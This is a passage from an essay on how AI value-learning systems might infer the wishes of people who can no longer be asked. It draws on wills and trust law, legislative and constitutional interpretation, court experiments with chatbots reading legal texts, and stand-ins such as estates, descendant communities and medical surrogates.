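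Historians object that the models learn from what survives in print, the complaint Polay and colleagues made about Talkie. Benjamin Breen, another historian, argues that training a model on nineteenth-century text does not necessarily give it a coherent point of view from that century. There are also doubts about simulated participants in general. In 2023, James Bisbee and colleagues compared a model's survey answers with those of living people and found that the model underrepresented minority opinions.

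A living population can expose a model's errors by answering the same survey. Yakura and colleagues point out that writings held back from training could test a model of one dead individual. A model of an era, they note, can be checked only against aggregate evidence such as polls. There are no polls of mill workers from the 1840s.

Running the model many times does not help. Suppose again that the workers were evenly split between reading A (shorter hours even at lower pay) and reading B, but that two thirds of the printed letters favoured A. A perfect model of those letters would favour A two thirds of the time. A researcher who ran it 10,000 times, as if surveying 10,000 workers, would calculate a margin of error of about one percentage point, but the estimate would be 17 points too high. Extra runs only measure the model more precisely, and on the validity ladder the result is still a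 claim about texts.

Varnum and colleagues' hope is more reasonable when the question is about what people wrote. With a good enough model, a researcher could estimate how likely a piece of advice on manners was to appear in a British or an American book of 1910, and how that likelihood changed over the next decade. Underwood and colleagues propose an experiment like this but think no current model is accurate enough for it.

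The model may still be useful to a researcher studying the weaver, as a source of suggestions. If it replies in her voice that she could not accept lower pay while her brother was out of work, the researcher has a reason to look for letters about family budgets. The reply may echo what real workers wrote, but it does not show which letters it came from, if any. The researcher has to find and read the letters before they can count as evidence.

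## Proving what a dead person wanted: wills and trusts

Courts have centuries of practice in deciding what dead people wanted. They usually have to do this when someone disputes a will, the document in which a person (the testator) says who should get their property after they die. In most American states, nobody can challenge a will until the testator has died. The Yale law professor John Langbein called this the "worst evidence" rule in 1994. As Antúnez (2013) explains in *Before the Party's Over*, the most important witness is dead by then, and courts have to rely largely on people who hope to inherit.

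In 2013, Arkansas, North Dakota, Ohio and Alaska let people prove a will while they were still alive to answer questions, although this can embarrass them and upset their families. Elsewhere, courts depend on rules about evidence, and developers could adapt five of these for systems that learn from people who can't be consulted.

### Decisions and passing thoughts

England's Wills Act of 1837, which many of its colonies copied, made a will valid only if the testator put it in writing and signed it with two witnesses present at the same time. These rules were meant to separate decisions about who should inherit from passing thoughts. Horton (2018), in *Partial Harmless Error for Wills*, sets out what legal scholars think such formalities achieve. They leave evidence of the testator's wishes, and the ceremony is a warning that the matter is serious. The witnesses may deter anyone who wants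 to bully or trick the testator. A standard form also saves courts from guessing whether someone meant a piece of paper to be a will.

Judges enforced the formalities so strictly that they often defeated the wishes the formalities were supposed to protect. One Californian wrote his will by hand, which made witnesses unnecessary, but used a rubber stamp for the name of his second home, Cragthorn. The state's Supreme Court rejected the will in 1920, accepting that his intention was obvious but considering this "beside the question".

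In 1975, South Australia let courts accept a document that fails the formal requirements for a will if there is strong evidence that the dead person intended it to be their will. Lawyers now call this the harmless-error rule. California adopted a limited version in 2009, which excuses missing witnesses but not a missing signature.

One of the first estates it affected was that of Gerard Caspary, a historian whose parents the Nazis murdered at Auschwitz. In May 2005, the day before he met an estate planner, he typed a page headed "Last Will" that left most of his estate to the Holocaust Museum in Washington. It also gave his executors "5% (?)" of the estate. Nobody witnessed the document. The planner drafted a proper estate plan and contacted him several times to arrange a signing, but he never replied, and he died almost three years after typing the page. He had also told the planner about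 the museum, so he almost certainly wanted it to benefit. It is less clear whether he had finished deciding, and the question mark suggests he hadn't. The parties settled, and the museum received a share.

A 1994 amendment in South Australia accidentally removed the requirement that the dead person had made a decision. Courts could then enforce any document that expressed someone's intentions for their property. One court accepted an instruction sheet that a woman had filled in for her solicitor, although she died before seeing the plan drafted from it. Parliament tightened the rule in 2000.

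Opponents of the harmless-error rule mostly fear that it will cause many more lawsuits. Horton found only five claims under the rule among 1,543 eligible estates in one California county, and only Caspary's led to a will contest that would not otherwise have happened. These were the rule's first years, when some lawyers may not have heard of it. But *Probate Litigation* (2022) also found that the rule did not make cases longer or more expensive.

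A value-learning system should similarly record how deliberately an author made each statement. A petition the weaver signed in front of her workmates, knowing that the mill's owner might read it, is better evidence of a decision than a complaint she dashed off after a long shift. But a missing signature should only reduce a statement's weight. A system that rejected unsigned statements would discard evidence like the phone video in which Jesse Beck said, four days before he died, that his brother should have all his possessions if anything happened to him. Montana's Supreme Court refused in 2024 to accept the video as a will, according to the law firm Proskauer's *January 2025 AFRs and 7520 Rate*, and the state's harmless-error rule covers only a "document or writing".

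### Evidence from outside the document

People may disagree about what a valid will means. New York judges will not let outside evidence change the meaning of a will whose language is unambiguous, as the law firm Cole Schotz explains in *The Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence to Draft Wills and Testamentary Devices*. This protects the wording the testator chose from relatives' claims, true or invented, about what the testator said. New Jersey judges look instead for the testator's "probable intention" and can add, delete or replace words to carry it out, as a New Jersey court confirmed in 2025.

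The New Jersey case of Engle v. Siegel (1977) shows how much this can matter. A couple and their children died in a hotel fire. The couple's wills split each estate equally between the husband's mother and the wife's mother if the whole family died. But one of the mothers had died before the fire, and under the usual rules the other would have inherited everything. The dead mother's heirs won after evidence of the couple's discussions with their lawyer showed that the couple had first wanted to name their two families, and chose the mothers only when the lawyer told them that "family" was imprecise.

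A New York court that followed the strict rule would probably have given everything to the surviving mother. Cole Schotz warns that a will there can be "facially clear but wrong" and leave the family with no remedy. A court also can't easily tell whether words are clear without knowing how their author used them. In *Estate of Duke* (2015), the Supreme Court of California describes a woman who left everything to the "Broude Trust Fund". The name sounds like a financial institution, but she used to call her siblings the "Broude Trust", and a court gave them the money. The weaver's remark about wages also seemed clear until the owner's offer of a bonus turned up.

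New Jersey's approach lets in more evidence, some of it unreliable. Popovic-Montag (2025) explains in *Contemplating the Potential Implications of AI-Generated Wills* that judges in Ontario prefer to hear from the lawyer who drafted the will and admits to a mistake. They are less comfortable with sworn statements from people who would benefit, which one judge called "often self-serving".

A value-learning system should examine the context before treating a passage as clear, as New Jersey does. Like Ontario, it should rely most on context that dates from when the passage was written and comes from people with nothing to gain. Software that labels values one paragraph at a time, like the tools that Friedman and colleagues built, in effect applies New York's rule, whether or not its users would have chosen it.

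### Correcting a clear text

Sometimes a will is clearly worded but its author made a mistake. In 1984 Irving Duke, a 72-year-old Californian, wrote a will by hand that left everything to his wife Beatrice, who was 58. If they died "at the same moment", two charities were to share the estate, in memory of his sister and his parents. He left his brother one dollar and disinherited everyone else. Beatrice died in 2002, and Duke died in 2007 without naming anyone to inherit in her place. His two nephews claimed the estate as his closest relatives.

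The lower courts ruled for the nephews. They held that the will was unambiguous and did not cover what had happened, so they would not consider the charities' evidence about what Duke had wanted. The appeal court conceded that the result did not seem to match his wishes, since he was unlikely to have made gifts in memory of his family that would take effect only if he and Beatrice died together.

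The Supreme Court of California then changed the law to let the state's courts correct even an unambiguous will, which is called reformation. Clear and convincing evidence must show that the testator made a mistake in expressing their intention when they wrote the will, and what specifically they intended at that time. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a trial judge to weigh the evidence.

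Both requirements concern Duke's thinking in 1984. If he had considered only dying before Beatrice or with her, the will was accurate. His mistake would then have been failing to update it after she died, which reformation does not cover. The court also distinguished his case from one in which a testator leaves someone money to live on for life, but the sum proves too small. To correct that will, a judge would have to work out what the testator would have written if they had known. The court called this "putative intent" and did not decide whether judges may act on it. New Jersey defines reformation more broadly, to include changes for unforeseen circumstances.

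The nephews objected that Duke could not confirm his intention, that anyone might claim to be an intended beneficiary, and that litigation would increase. The court's best reply was that judges already used the same kinds of evidence to interpret ambiguous wills and to prove the contents of lost ones. It also expected the high standard of proof to filter out weak claims.

"Clear and convincing" lies between "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil cases, and "beyond reasonable doubt". Courts don't define it as a number, but American judges who answered a survey in the early 1980s put it at about 75% on average. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

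Two findings can each meet a standard of proof even when the chance that both are true falls below it. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that Duke made a mistake and, if he did, 80% likely that he meant the charities to inherit. Each finding passes a 75% threshold, but the chance that both are true is only 64%. A judge can treat each finding as settled once it passes, while a system that will use its conclusion in further calculations should carry forward the 64%.

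*Estate of Canova*, a New Jersey case from February 2026, shows the opposite danger, that a court may correct a will that contains no mistake. When Marianne Canova divorced in the 1970s, she agreed that if she sold the family home, half the proceeds would go into a trust for her two sons. She lived there until she died in 2022. Her will left everything to a children's hospital and disinherited both sons "for personal reasons well-known to them". One son asked a court to rewrite the will to match the divorce agreement. The executor sold the house for $355,000 while the case was pending, and the trial judge later granted the son's request.

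The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, in *In the Matter of the Estate of Marianne Canova* (2026), reversed this, reasoning that the will was unambiguous and that Canova had never sold the house herself. The first reason fits poorly with New Jersey's own trust law, which lets courts correct even unambiguous documents (Justia, *Section 3B:31-31*, 2023). But the result would be right under California's test too, because the divorce agreement was evidence of what she had once promised, not of a mistake in what she wrote in 2019.

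In the weaver's case, this test separates corrections from guesses. Suppose she signed a petition for a ten-hour day at unchanged wages. If the minutes of the meeting that approved it show that the workers voted for ten hours "at whatever wage", and the printer used an old form, a system could correct the text to reading A and note the evidence. If a researcher only thinks she would have accepted less pay once she knew the owner would never agree, the petition should stay as it is.

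Correction also depends on someone keeping the original instructions. Popovic-Montag points out that if a chatbot drafts a will, no lawyer can testify to what the testator asked for, and the prompts may be lost. Any system that writes down people's wishes for them should therefore save exactly what they typed.

### Witnesses with something to gain

Suppose the mill owner's son reports that the weaver once told him she would happily take lower pay for a shorter day. She can't deny it, and lower wages would save him money.

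English and American courts once refused to hear testimony from anyone with a stake in a case. The California Law Revision Commission's *Recommendation Relating to the Dead Man Statute* explains that legislatures abandoned this rule because interested people often know important facts, and judges and juries can allow for their bias. But many American states kept an exception in their dead man's statutes, which prevent people with a stake in a case from testifying about their dealings with someone who has died. Because death has silenced one side, the law treats both sides equally by "sealing the lips" of the other, a phrase that appears in Lord Lindley's *Dead Mans Statute CLE* (2024). In a 1980s dispute over whether someone had revoked a will, the Illinois Supreme Court agreed that Laura Babcock could not testify about her conversations with the deceased.

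Wilson's *Recent Developments Under the Dead Man Statute* reported that every modern writer on evidence condemned dead man statutes. These laws stop some false claims, but they also defeat honest people whose only proof is their own testimony. The law firm McDermott's *States Continue to Bury Testimony From the Grave* describes a woman who could not prove how she had been injured because the person she was suing had died. Wisconsin's version could exclude even "overwhelming evidence of a testator's intent", according to Axley's *No More Zombie Litigation* (2017). The state's Supreme Court voted unanimously to repeal it in 2017. By McDermott's count, that brought the number of states without such a law to thirty, though New York still has one.

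California repealed its statute and instead lets a dead person's estate answer a claim against it with that person's own statements, which is a better way to address the imbalance.

A value-learning system should treat the son's report similarly, by keeping it, recording his interest in the outcome, and searching for the weaver's own words on the subject. Suppose the son would make this report 90% of the time if reading A were right and 60% of the time if it were wrong. His testimony then raises the probability of A from 75% to 82%. A dead man's statute would exclude the testimony and leave the probability at 75%, while a system that accepted his report without question would treat A as certain.

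### When a wish can no longer come true

When the purpose of a charitable gift becomes impossible, courts may use the doctrine of cy-près (law French for "as near as possible") to redirect the money to the nearest workable purpose. Traditionally, they must also find that the donor had a general charitable aim beyond the exact purpose named. Without cy-près, the money would usually go back to the donor's heirs.

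Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left one fund to turn public opinion against slavery and another to help people who had escaped from it. In 1867, two years after the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the first fund to educating freed people in the South and the second to poor Black people in and around Boston. This seems close to what Jackson wanted, but some abolitionists would rather have used the money to campaign for Black men's right to vote. Schools come closer to his wishes if he aimed to help the victims of slavery, but the campaign does if he aimed to change the country's politics.

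The Barnes Foundation is the best-known case in which critics accused a court of rewriting a donor's wishes. Albert Barnes hung his collection of modern paintings in a gallery outside Philadelphia that he ran as a school. Barnes died in 1951, and his trust required the pictures to stay exactly where they were. By the early 2000s the foundation was short of money, and three large charities offered to help it raise $150 million if it moved into the city. Judge Stanley Ott approved the move in 2004. The new building reproduces the original arrangement of the pictures, but a 2009 documentary, *The Art of the Steal*, portrayed the move as a betrayal.

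Ott used a related doctrine called deviation, which lets a court change how trustees carry out a trust's purpose but not the purpose itself. His critics thought the location was part of Barnes's purpose. Supporters could reply that a bankrupt foundation would have served none of Barnes's aims. In 2008 Ott ruled that a group of opponents had no legal standing to object.

Redirecting a wish requires guessing what the person would have wanted, the kind of guess that the Supreme Court of California avoided in Duke's case. A value-learning system will often face the same problem. The weaver's mill, for example, has closed, so nobody can shorten its hours. Someone applying her letter to warehouse workers today might read it as a wish for free evenings, for rest, or for more control over their own time. The more generally her wish is read, the more policies count as "near" what she wanted, until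 almost any policy does. The system should first show that the original wish is impossible to carry out, then make the smallest change that works. It should store the result as a decision by living people and never train on it as though the weaver had said it.

### How a diary differs from a will

People write wills to direct others after they die, but few keep diaries for that reason. Suppose the weaver wrote in her diary in 1845, "I do not mind the long hours so much now". The entry only reports how she felt, and she may have been wrong about that, or trying to cheer herself up. If she had written "I leave my loom to my sister" in a valid will, the words would have given her sister the loom. Once a court establishes what a testator intended, it has answered its question, but someone interpreting the diary must still ask whether the entry was true.

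The difference can also reverse the ranking of the documents. Formalities help identify the wishes a person wanted others to act on, so the petition counts for more than the diary when the question is whether the weaver has a claim. But she had reasons to make the petition sound moderate and fewer reasons to disguise her feelings in private, so the diary may be the better source for someone studying what people valued in 1845. Using the diary also raises a problem that wills seldom do, because she may not have wanted anyone to read it.

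People who make wills can find out what the law requires, or pay a lawyer who knows, but the weaver could not have known what kind of statement a developer would look for almost two centuries later. A system that accepted only signed and witnessed documents would mostly learn the values of people who had property to leave.

Courts also have to give the property to someone. If nobody can prove what the dead person wanted, it goes to their relatives in an order that the law fixes in advance. No such order exists for values, and a system that has to produce an answer may use the opinions of present-day annotators instead, with no sign that it has done so. But unlike a court, a system need not be required to answer. If the weaver's papers don't show whether she would have taken lower pay, it can record both readings and the evidence for each.

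## Reading constitutions and statutes whose makers are gone

Unlike a will, a law may have hundreds of authors, who may have wanted different things. Britain's Factory Act of 1847 limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. Some members of Parliament voted for it to protect the workers' health. Others were landowners who may have wanted to punish the mill owners for campaigning against tariffs on imported grain, which Parliament had repealed the year before. A system that treats the Act as evidence of what Parliament valued has to combine these motives somehow. Judges have the same difficulty when an old law is unclear, and they have found several ways around it.

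### Whether a group can have an intention

In March 1844 the House of Commons debated an earlier bill on factory hours. Members rejected a twelve-hour limit by three votes, then a ten-hour limit by seven. A few voted against both, some because they wanted an eleven-hour limit. The House as a whole had no consistent view, even though each member may have had one.

The order of voting can also decide the result. Suppose Parliament has three blocs of equal size (this example is invented):

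- The reformers prefer a limit of ten hours, then eleven, then twelve.
- The moderates prefer eleven, then twelve, then ten.
- The mill owners' friends prefer twelve, then ten, then eleven, because they expect a limit as strict as ten to be repealed quickly.

Two blocs prefer ten to eleven, two prefer eleven to twelve, and two prefer twelve to ten. If members vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. A historian who saw only the resulting Act might learn more about who set the agenda than about what members wanted. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle summed up this problem in the title of a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*.

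The legal scholar Max Radin argued in 1930 that several hundred legislators who vote for the same law are very unlikely to have the same situations in mind. Richard Ekins replied in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012) that a legislature can still act on a shared plan, much as a team can, and that its members know which plan they are voting for. His argument is convincing for matters that the members debated, but much less so for cases that nobody considered, which are the ones that usually end up in court.

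A petition from a thousand mill workers raises the same problem. They all agreed to ask for a ten-hour day at unchanged wages, but some may have cared only about the hours and accepted the wage clause to keep the others' support.

### From intention to public meaning

In 1985 Edwin Meese, the US attorney general, called on judges to follow the original intention of the people who wrote and ratified the Constitution. Critics objected that a group may not share a single intention, and that the drafters had met in secret. James Madison's notes of their debates were not published until 1840, so the people who ratified the document in the 1780s could not have read them. In 1986 Antonin Scalia, soon to join the Supreme Court, urged his allies to look for the original meaning of the words instead.

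Most originalists now want to know what a text conveyed to reasonable readers when it became law, as Pruss and Allen (2025) explain in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Textualists, who now dominate the interpretation of American statutes, ask much the same question about ordinary legislation. The answer does not depend on anyone's private thoughts, and the evidence is public, so anyone can check a claim about the word "commerce" against newspapers, dictionaries and other laws of the 1780s. The approach is also fairer to people who had to obey the law, because they could read it but had no way to know what its makers privately intended.

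Textualism gives up the author's purpose, which Skinner's method was designed to recover. Pruss and Allen use the old example of a park sign that bans vehicles. A baby stroller fits one dictionary's definition of a vehicle, but whoever put up the sign was probably not worried about strollers. Many textualists reply that reasonable readers take context into account. But the more purpose they count as context, the closer they come to asking what the author wanted.

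*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) shows how far a statute's meaning can differ from what its makers expected. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this ban protects gay and transgender workers. It reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, treats him worse because of his sex. Hardly anyone in Congress in 1964 would have expected this result. The dissenting justices looked for the original public meaning, as the majority did, but reached the opposite answer.

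A court can reasonably decide that only the words are law. The same rule would not suit a preference-learning system, which is built to learn what people wanted. A correct reading of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 could attribute to the legislators who passed it a wish that most of them never had. The system can use a text's public meaning to check what the text could have communicated, but it needs other evidence of what people wanted.

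### The dead hand

According to the dead-hand objection, people now alive need a reason to obey an old constitution, even if judges know exactly what it meant. Thomas Jefferson made this case in a letter to Madison in September 1789, writing that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not bind those who come after. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that a law should lapse after about 19 years, because most of the people who had agreed to it would be dead.

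Madison replied that the living inherit benefits as well as burdens. The debts of the American Revolution, for example, had paid for something later generations would enjoy. He also feared that constantly expiring laws would cause disorder, and suggested that people consent to an old law by leaving it in place.

Madison's argument treats silence as consent, but Americans cannot easily object. Amending the US Constitution requires the approval of three quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 can block a change, and the 13 least populous contain less than 5% of the population. Most Americans could dislike a clause for decades without managing to remove it. The argument works better for an ordinary British statute, which a simple majority in Parliament can repeal.

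Michael McConnell, a law professor and former judge, made a different reply in 1998. He argued that if the dead have no right to rule, current legislatures should be free to do as they like, but it does not follow that judges should update the Constitution for them. Other originalists say that the Constitution binds Americans because living officials and citizens still accept it as law, and that what they have accepted is its original meaning. That answer is weaker for people whose ancestors had no say. For example, no woman sat in the Parliament of 1847 or could vote for its members, although its Factory Act limited how long women could work.

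Jefferson's objection concerns whether the living should obey the dead, not what the dead meant. A historian can use an old constitution to learn what its makers valued without accepting their authority. But a developer who trains an assistant to act on those values gives the dead some power over the living, and so needs to answer the objection.

### Choosing a reading that someone will correct

The Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge set out a more practical approach in *Statutory Default Rules* (2008). He argued that when a law's meaning is unclear, judges should pick the reading that best satisfies "enactable" preferences, meaning those that could have passed into law. This partly avoids the problem of group intention, since a judge has to predict what would have survived the votes and vetoes rather than find a single intention that the lawmakers shared.

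Elhauge thinks judges interpreting an unclear statute should follow what the present government would enact, if recent official actions reliably show this and the statute's wording allows it. Otherwise, they should estimate what the enacting legislature would have preferred. Elhauge argues that a legislature would want its successors' views to prevail over its own because the rule gives legislators influence over all unclear older laws while they are in office, which they value more than influence over their own laws after they leave.

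When judges cannot estimate either preference with any confidence, Elhauge recommends the reading most likely to make the legislature respond, even if it is a little less likely to be what the legislature wants. He explains the rule of lenity this way, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Prosecutors can easily get a legislature's attention if a court reads a law too narrowly, but people accused of crimes seldom can if a court reads it too broadly.

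To see why this can work, suppose there is a 60% chance that the legislature wants a broad reading and a 40% chance that it wants a narrow one. If the court wrongly chooses the broad reading, the chance that the legislature will correct it is 10%. If the court wrongly chooses the narrow one, the chance is 90%, because prosecutors will complain.

| The court's choice | Right at once | Wrong, then corrected | Right in the end |
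|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading | 60% | 40% × 10% = 4% | 64% |
| Narrow reading | 40% | 60% × 90% = 54% | 94% |

The less likely reading gives a much better final result, but a wrong reading may harm people until it is corrected. Elhauge accepts that courts should not choose the less likely reading when this interim harm would be too great.

Something similar happened to the Factory Act of 1847, though nobody planned it. Mill owners kept women at the mill from early morning until late evening by working them in relays, with long unpaid gaps, so that none worked more than ten hours. The Court of Exchequer allowed this in *Ryder v. Mills* (1850). The judges accepted that Parliament had probably meant to prevent it, but held that a law imposing penalties had to be read strictly. The workers had allies in Parliament, which within months passed a new Act confining women's work to a fixed twelve-hour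 period with an hour and a half for meals. This ended the relays but allowed ten and a half hours of work on weekdays. The correction therefore shows what the Parliament of 1850 could agree on, which was not quite what the Parliament of 1847 had enacted.

The device fails when no living body can answer. If both chances of correction in the table fall to zero, the broad reading is right 60% of the time and the narrow one 40%, so the court should choose the reading more likely to be right.

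Living people can respond on behalf of a dead population, but they can only supply evidence of what that population wanted. Suppose a project publishes the provisional finding that mill workers would have accepted lower pay for shorter hours. A trade union descended from the weavers' societies, or a historian who has spent years on wage disputes, might produce minutes that contradict it. If two readings are almost equally likely, the project could publish the one that people with unexamined records are most likely to dispute. It would have to label the finding as provisional and tell those people about it. A lack of replies would be weak evidence for the finding at best, since the relevant minutes may have been lost.

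### Asking a chatbot what a law means

Judges have recently begun to consider language models as another source of evidence about meaning. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge and a textualist, considered whether an insurance policy that covered landscaping also covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", then whether installing the trampoline counted, and the answer was yes. In a separate opinion, he proposed that such models become "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit". He argued that they learn from everyday language and are cheap and easy to use. He also thought them "probably less vulnerable to manipulation than dictionaries", provided judges disclose what they asked.

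Later that year, Newsom put a question about the phrase "physically restrained" to three chatbots, ten times each. Their answers mostly agreed.

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, repeated several experiments by supporters of using language models to interpret legal texts. When they put Newsom's trampoline questions to GPT-3.5, it answered that trampolines were not landscaping. They traced the difference from Newsom's result to chance wording in the model's first reply, which defined landscaping. If the definition ended with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include trampolines as to exclude them. If the definition repeated the phrase "ordinary meaning", the model usually excluded them.

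They also tested a dispute over a prenuptial agreement. A wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn the case and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing ended the marriage under the contract. The model in the supporters' original experiment favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1. A later version of the same model favored the first by more than 2 to 1, but switched back to the second when the sentence it was completing referred to "the date of the" filing. When Grimmelman and colleagues offered the two answers as options A and B, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 both tended to choose A, whichever filing it stood for. This weakens the supporters' suggestion that judges check one model against another, because two models can agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the contract.

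A judge could also influence the answer without meaning to. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, gave Newsom's questions to Ministral, a small open model, and got answers much like the ones he got. But when they added the neutral-sounding words "If not, what would you call it?" to the trampoline question, Ministral said the work was not typically landscaping. This was one run of one model on two phrases, and Waldon and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

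Some of the same researchers ran a much larger follow-up test, reported in *Prompting from the bench* (2025). Purushothama, Min and colleagues took 138 insurance disputes on which more than 1,300 Americans had already given their opinions. They asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes or no" or asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict all nine times.

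That figure makes the better models look worse than they were. GPT-4 gave the same verdict to at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes, and one of the phrasings, a double negative, would confuse many people. Even so, GPT-4's answers predicted the human majority 83% of the time in the best case, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Purushothama and colleagues used the human answers to set the cut-off for that score, so a judge without a survey could expect somewhat lower accuracy. In one dispute, paint from a cracked bathtub had damaged a sculptor's house. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her under a policy for escaping water, but only 17% of people did.

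Defenders of the method point out that judges disagree with ordinary people too. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Eric Martínez found in 2025 that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases, and concluded that the model matched laypeople's views at least as well as the courts had. Kruse (2026) used GPT-4o to imitate the 2,835 participants in a survey about what counts as a vehicle, and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real distributions of answers. This is encouraging, but the survey covered only one word, and researchers had published it years earlier.

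Most of these experiments used models now several generations old. When Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 in 2026, they found it fairly robust to changes of wording when it reasoned before answering, though its answers still diverged from people's. The instability may therefore be temporary. Catanzaro, in *The Dead Law Theory*, thinks reliability doesn't matter, because models manipulate symbols without access to their meaning. He adds that originalists are badly placed to resist using models, because if meaning is a fact about past usage, a machine that measures usage is the obvious tool. Pruss and Allen object on political grounds, arguing that even a perfect prediction of how ordinary people understand a law would not make a ruling more democratic or spare judges from choosing between values.

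### Constitutional questions and counter-arguments

Those choices are easiest to see in constitutional cases. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two disputes that the Supreme Court had recently settled, on abortion and on race in university admissions. They gave each model four versions of its instructions. The longer originalist version explained that the original meaning is often unclear, and that judges may then consider precedent and moral reasoning. The two models gave identical answers:

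| Instructions to the model | Are all bans on abortion before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court end race-conscious admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| No method specified | Yes | No |
| Decide as a liberal who thinks the Constitution evolves | Yes | No |
| Decide as an originalist (short version) | No | Yes |
| Decide as an originalist (longer version) | Yes | Yes |

The last answer on admissions comes from Coan and Surden's table of results. In their discussion, they write instead that the longer version led the models to keep the existing precedent in both cases.

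The result depended largely on the method, which the user still had to choose. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment". The originalist answer on admissions is also suspicious, because they report a fairly strong consensus among scholars that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, permits such policies. The models may have learned that originalists today tend to be conservative, and answered as modern conservatives would instead of applying the 1868 meaning.

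Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counter-arguments and asked for a new decision. Both models reversed their decisions in all eight cases. The test was small, and the instruction to "rewrite your decision" probably encouraged a change. Coan and Surden offer it only as an illustration, and stress that the fair comparison is with human judges, who also have faults.

The reversals do bear on whether a model could replace the living body in Elhauge's scheme. A model that changes its answer when given standard arguments for either side would object to a right reading as readily as to a wrong one, so its objections would not be evidence that a reading is wrong. Newer models may be harder to sway, but anyone using one as an objector should first test it on readings already known to be right.

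A model's written reasons may not reveal why it chose an answer. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT an appeal that researchers had earlier given to judges and law students. GPT never mentioned policy in its explanations, while 16% of the judges and 63% of the students did. But the judges' explanations were also incomplete, since they avoided mentioning sympathy, which seemed to affect their decisions. Models and courts can also disagree about whether a text is ambiguous. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) found that GPT-4 Turbo and a federal appeals court did so in four of eight cases.

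Waldon and colleagues warn that a model asked what a word meant in 1791 may not draw on text from 1791, even if its training data included plenty. Researchers discovered GPT-4's mistake about the bathtub by asking living people the same question, but nobody surveyed the readers of 1791. Waldon and colleagues suggest using models to find arguments that a judge has overlooked, not to deliver verdicts. A judge can check an argument about an old word against the newspapers of the time, even if the model that suggested it is unreliable.

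## Appointing someone to object for the absent

A trade union or a historian might dispute a published reading of the weaver's letter, but only if they come across it and care enough to reply. A project that wants its readings challenged reliably could appoint a stand-in, meaning a person, institution or model that speaks or objects on behalf of an absent source. Hospitals and courts have long appointed stand-ins, so there is some evidence of how well they do the job.

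### The candidates

The people who know most about an absent person often have the most to gain from a particular reading of that person's values. It also matters whether anyone can overrule them.

| Stand-in | What it can draw on | What it stands to gain | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Memories and family papers | An inheritance, relief from the strain of care, the family's good name | Other relatives, doctors or a court, depending on the decision |
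| Court-appointed guardian | Records and interviews, often about a stranger | A fee, and less work if the case ends quickly | The court |
| Estate | The will, private papers and copyrights | Royalties and control over a reputation | A court, usually only if someone sues |
| Descendant community | Inherited stories, customs and records that outsiders may not have seen | Recognition, money or the return of property | Museum boards, governments and courts |
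| Expert panel | The surviving sources and their context | Support for its members' own theories | Whoever appointed it |
| Language model | Its training data and any documents in the prompt | Nothing itself, though its developer may gain | Anyone who can change the prompt |

Estates can do lasting damage if nobody stops them in time. Stephen Joyce, who controlled the estate of his grandfather, the novelist James Joyce, announced in 1988 that he had destroyed letters from his aunt Lucia. He also refused many scholars permission to quote. One of them, Carol Shloss, had to sue before she could publish material she had cut from her biography of Lucia. Lucia spent much of her life in psychiatric hospitals and may well have wanted privacy, but the letters might have shown whether she did.

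Descendant communities have recently gained more power to object. Since January 2024, US museums that receive federal money have needed consent from descendants, tribes or Native Hawaiian organisations before they display or study Native American remains and sacred objects. This power is less secure when it depends on the institution's goodwill. At Montpelier, James Madison's plantation in Virginia, the board agreed in 2021 to share control equally with descendants of the people enslaved there. In March 2022 the board revoked the descendants' committee's right to choose its own representatives, and it gave way only after a public outcry.

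Being descended from the mill workers is an imperfect qualification for speaking about them. Some of the workers died childless, and a weaver's great-great-granddaughter may own a factory. If her family remembers only that the weaver was "always for the ten hours", that memory fits both reading A (shorter hours even at lower pay) and reading B (shorter hours only at the same pay).

A stand-in does not always need to know the person. Judges sometimes appoint a guardian for people who do not exist yet, such as unborn grandchildren who might inherit from a trust. The guardian can oppose a deal that would leave them with nothing, because it is safe to assume they would rather have the money. It is less safe to assume that the weaver would, or would not, have given up wages for free evenings.

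### How often relatives are right

Medicine has the best measurements of how accurate stand-ins are. When patients can't decide for themselves and have left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative, called a surrogate, for a substituted judgment. This means making the choice the patient would have made, even if the surrogate would choose differently. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have chosen with a moral claim that the answer should determine the decision.

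Unconscious patients can't say what treatment they would want, so researchers ask people who can still answer what they would want in an imagined illness, and separately ask each person's surrogate to predict the answer. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of this kind. The studies covered 151 scenarios and collected 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or prolong life.

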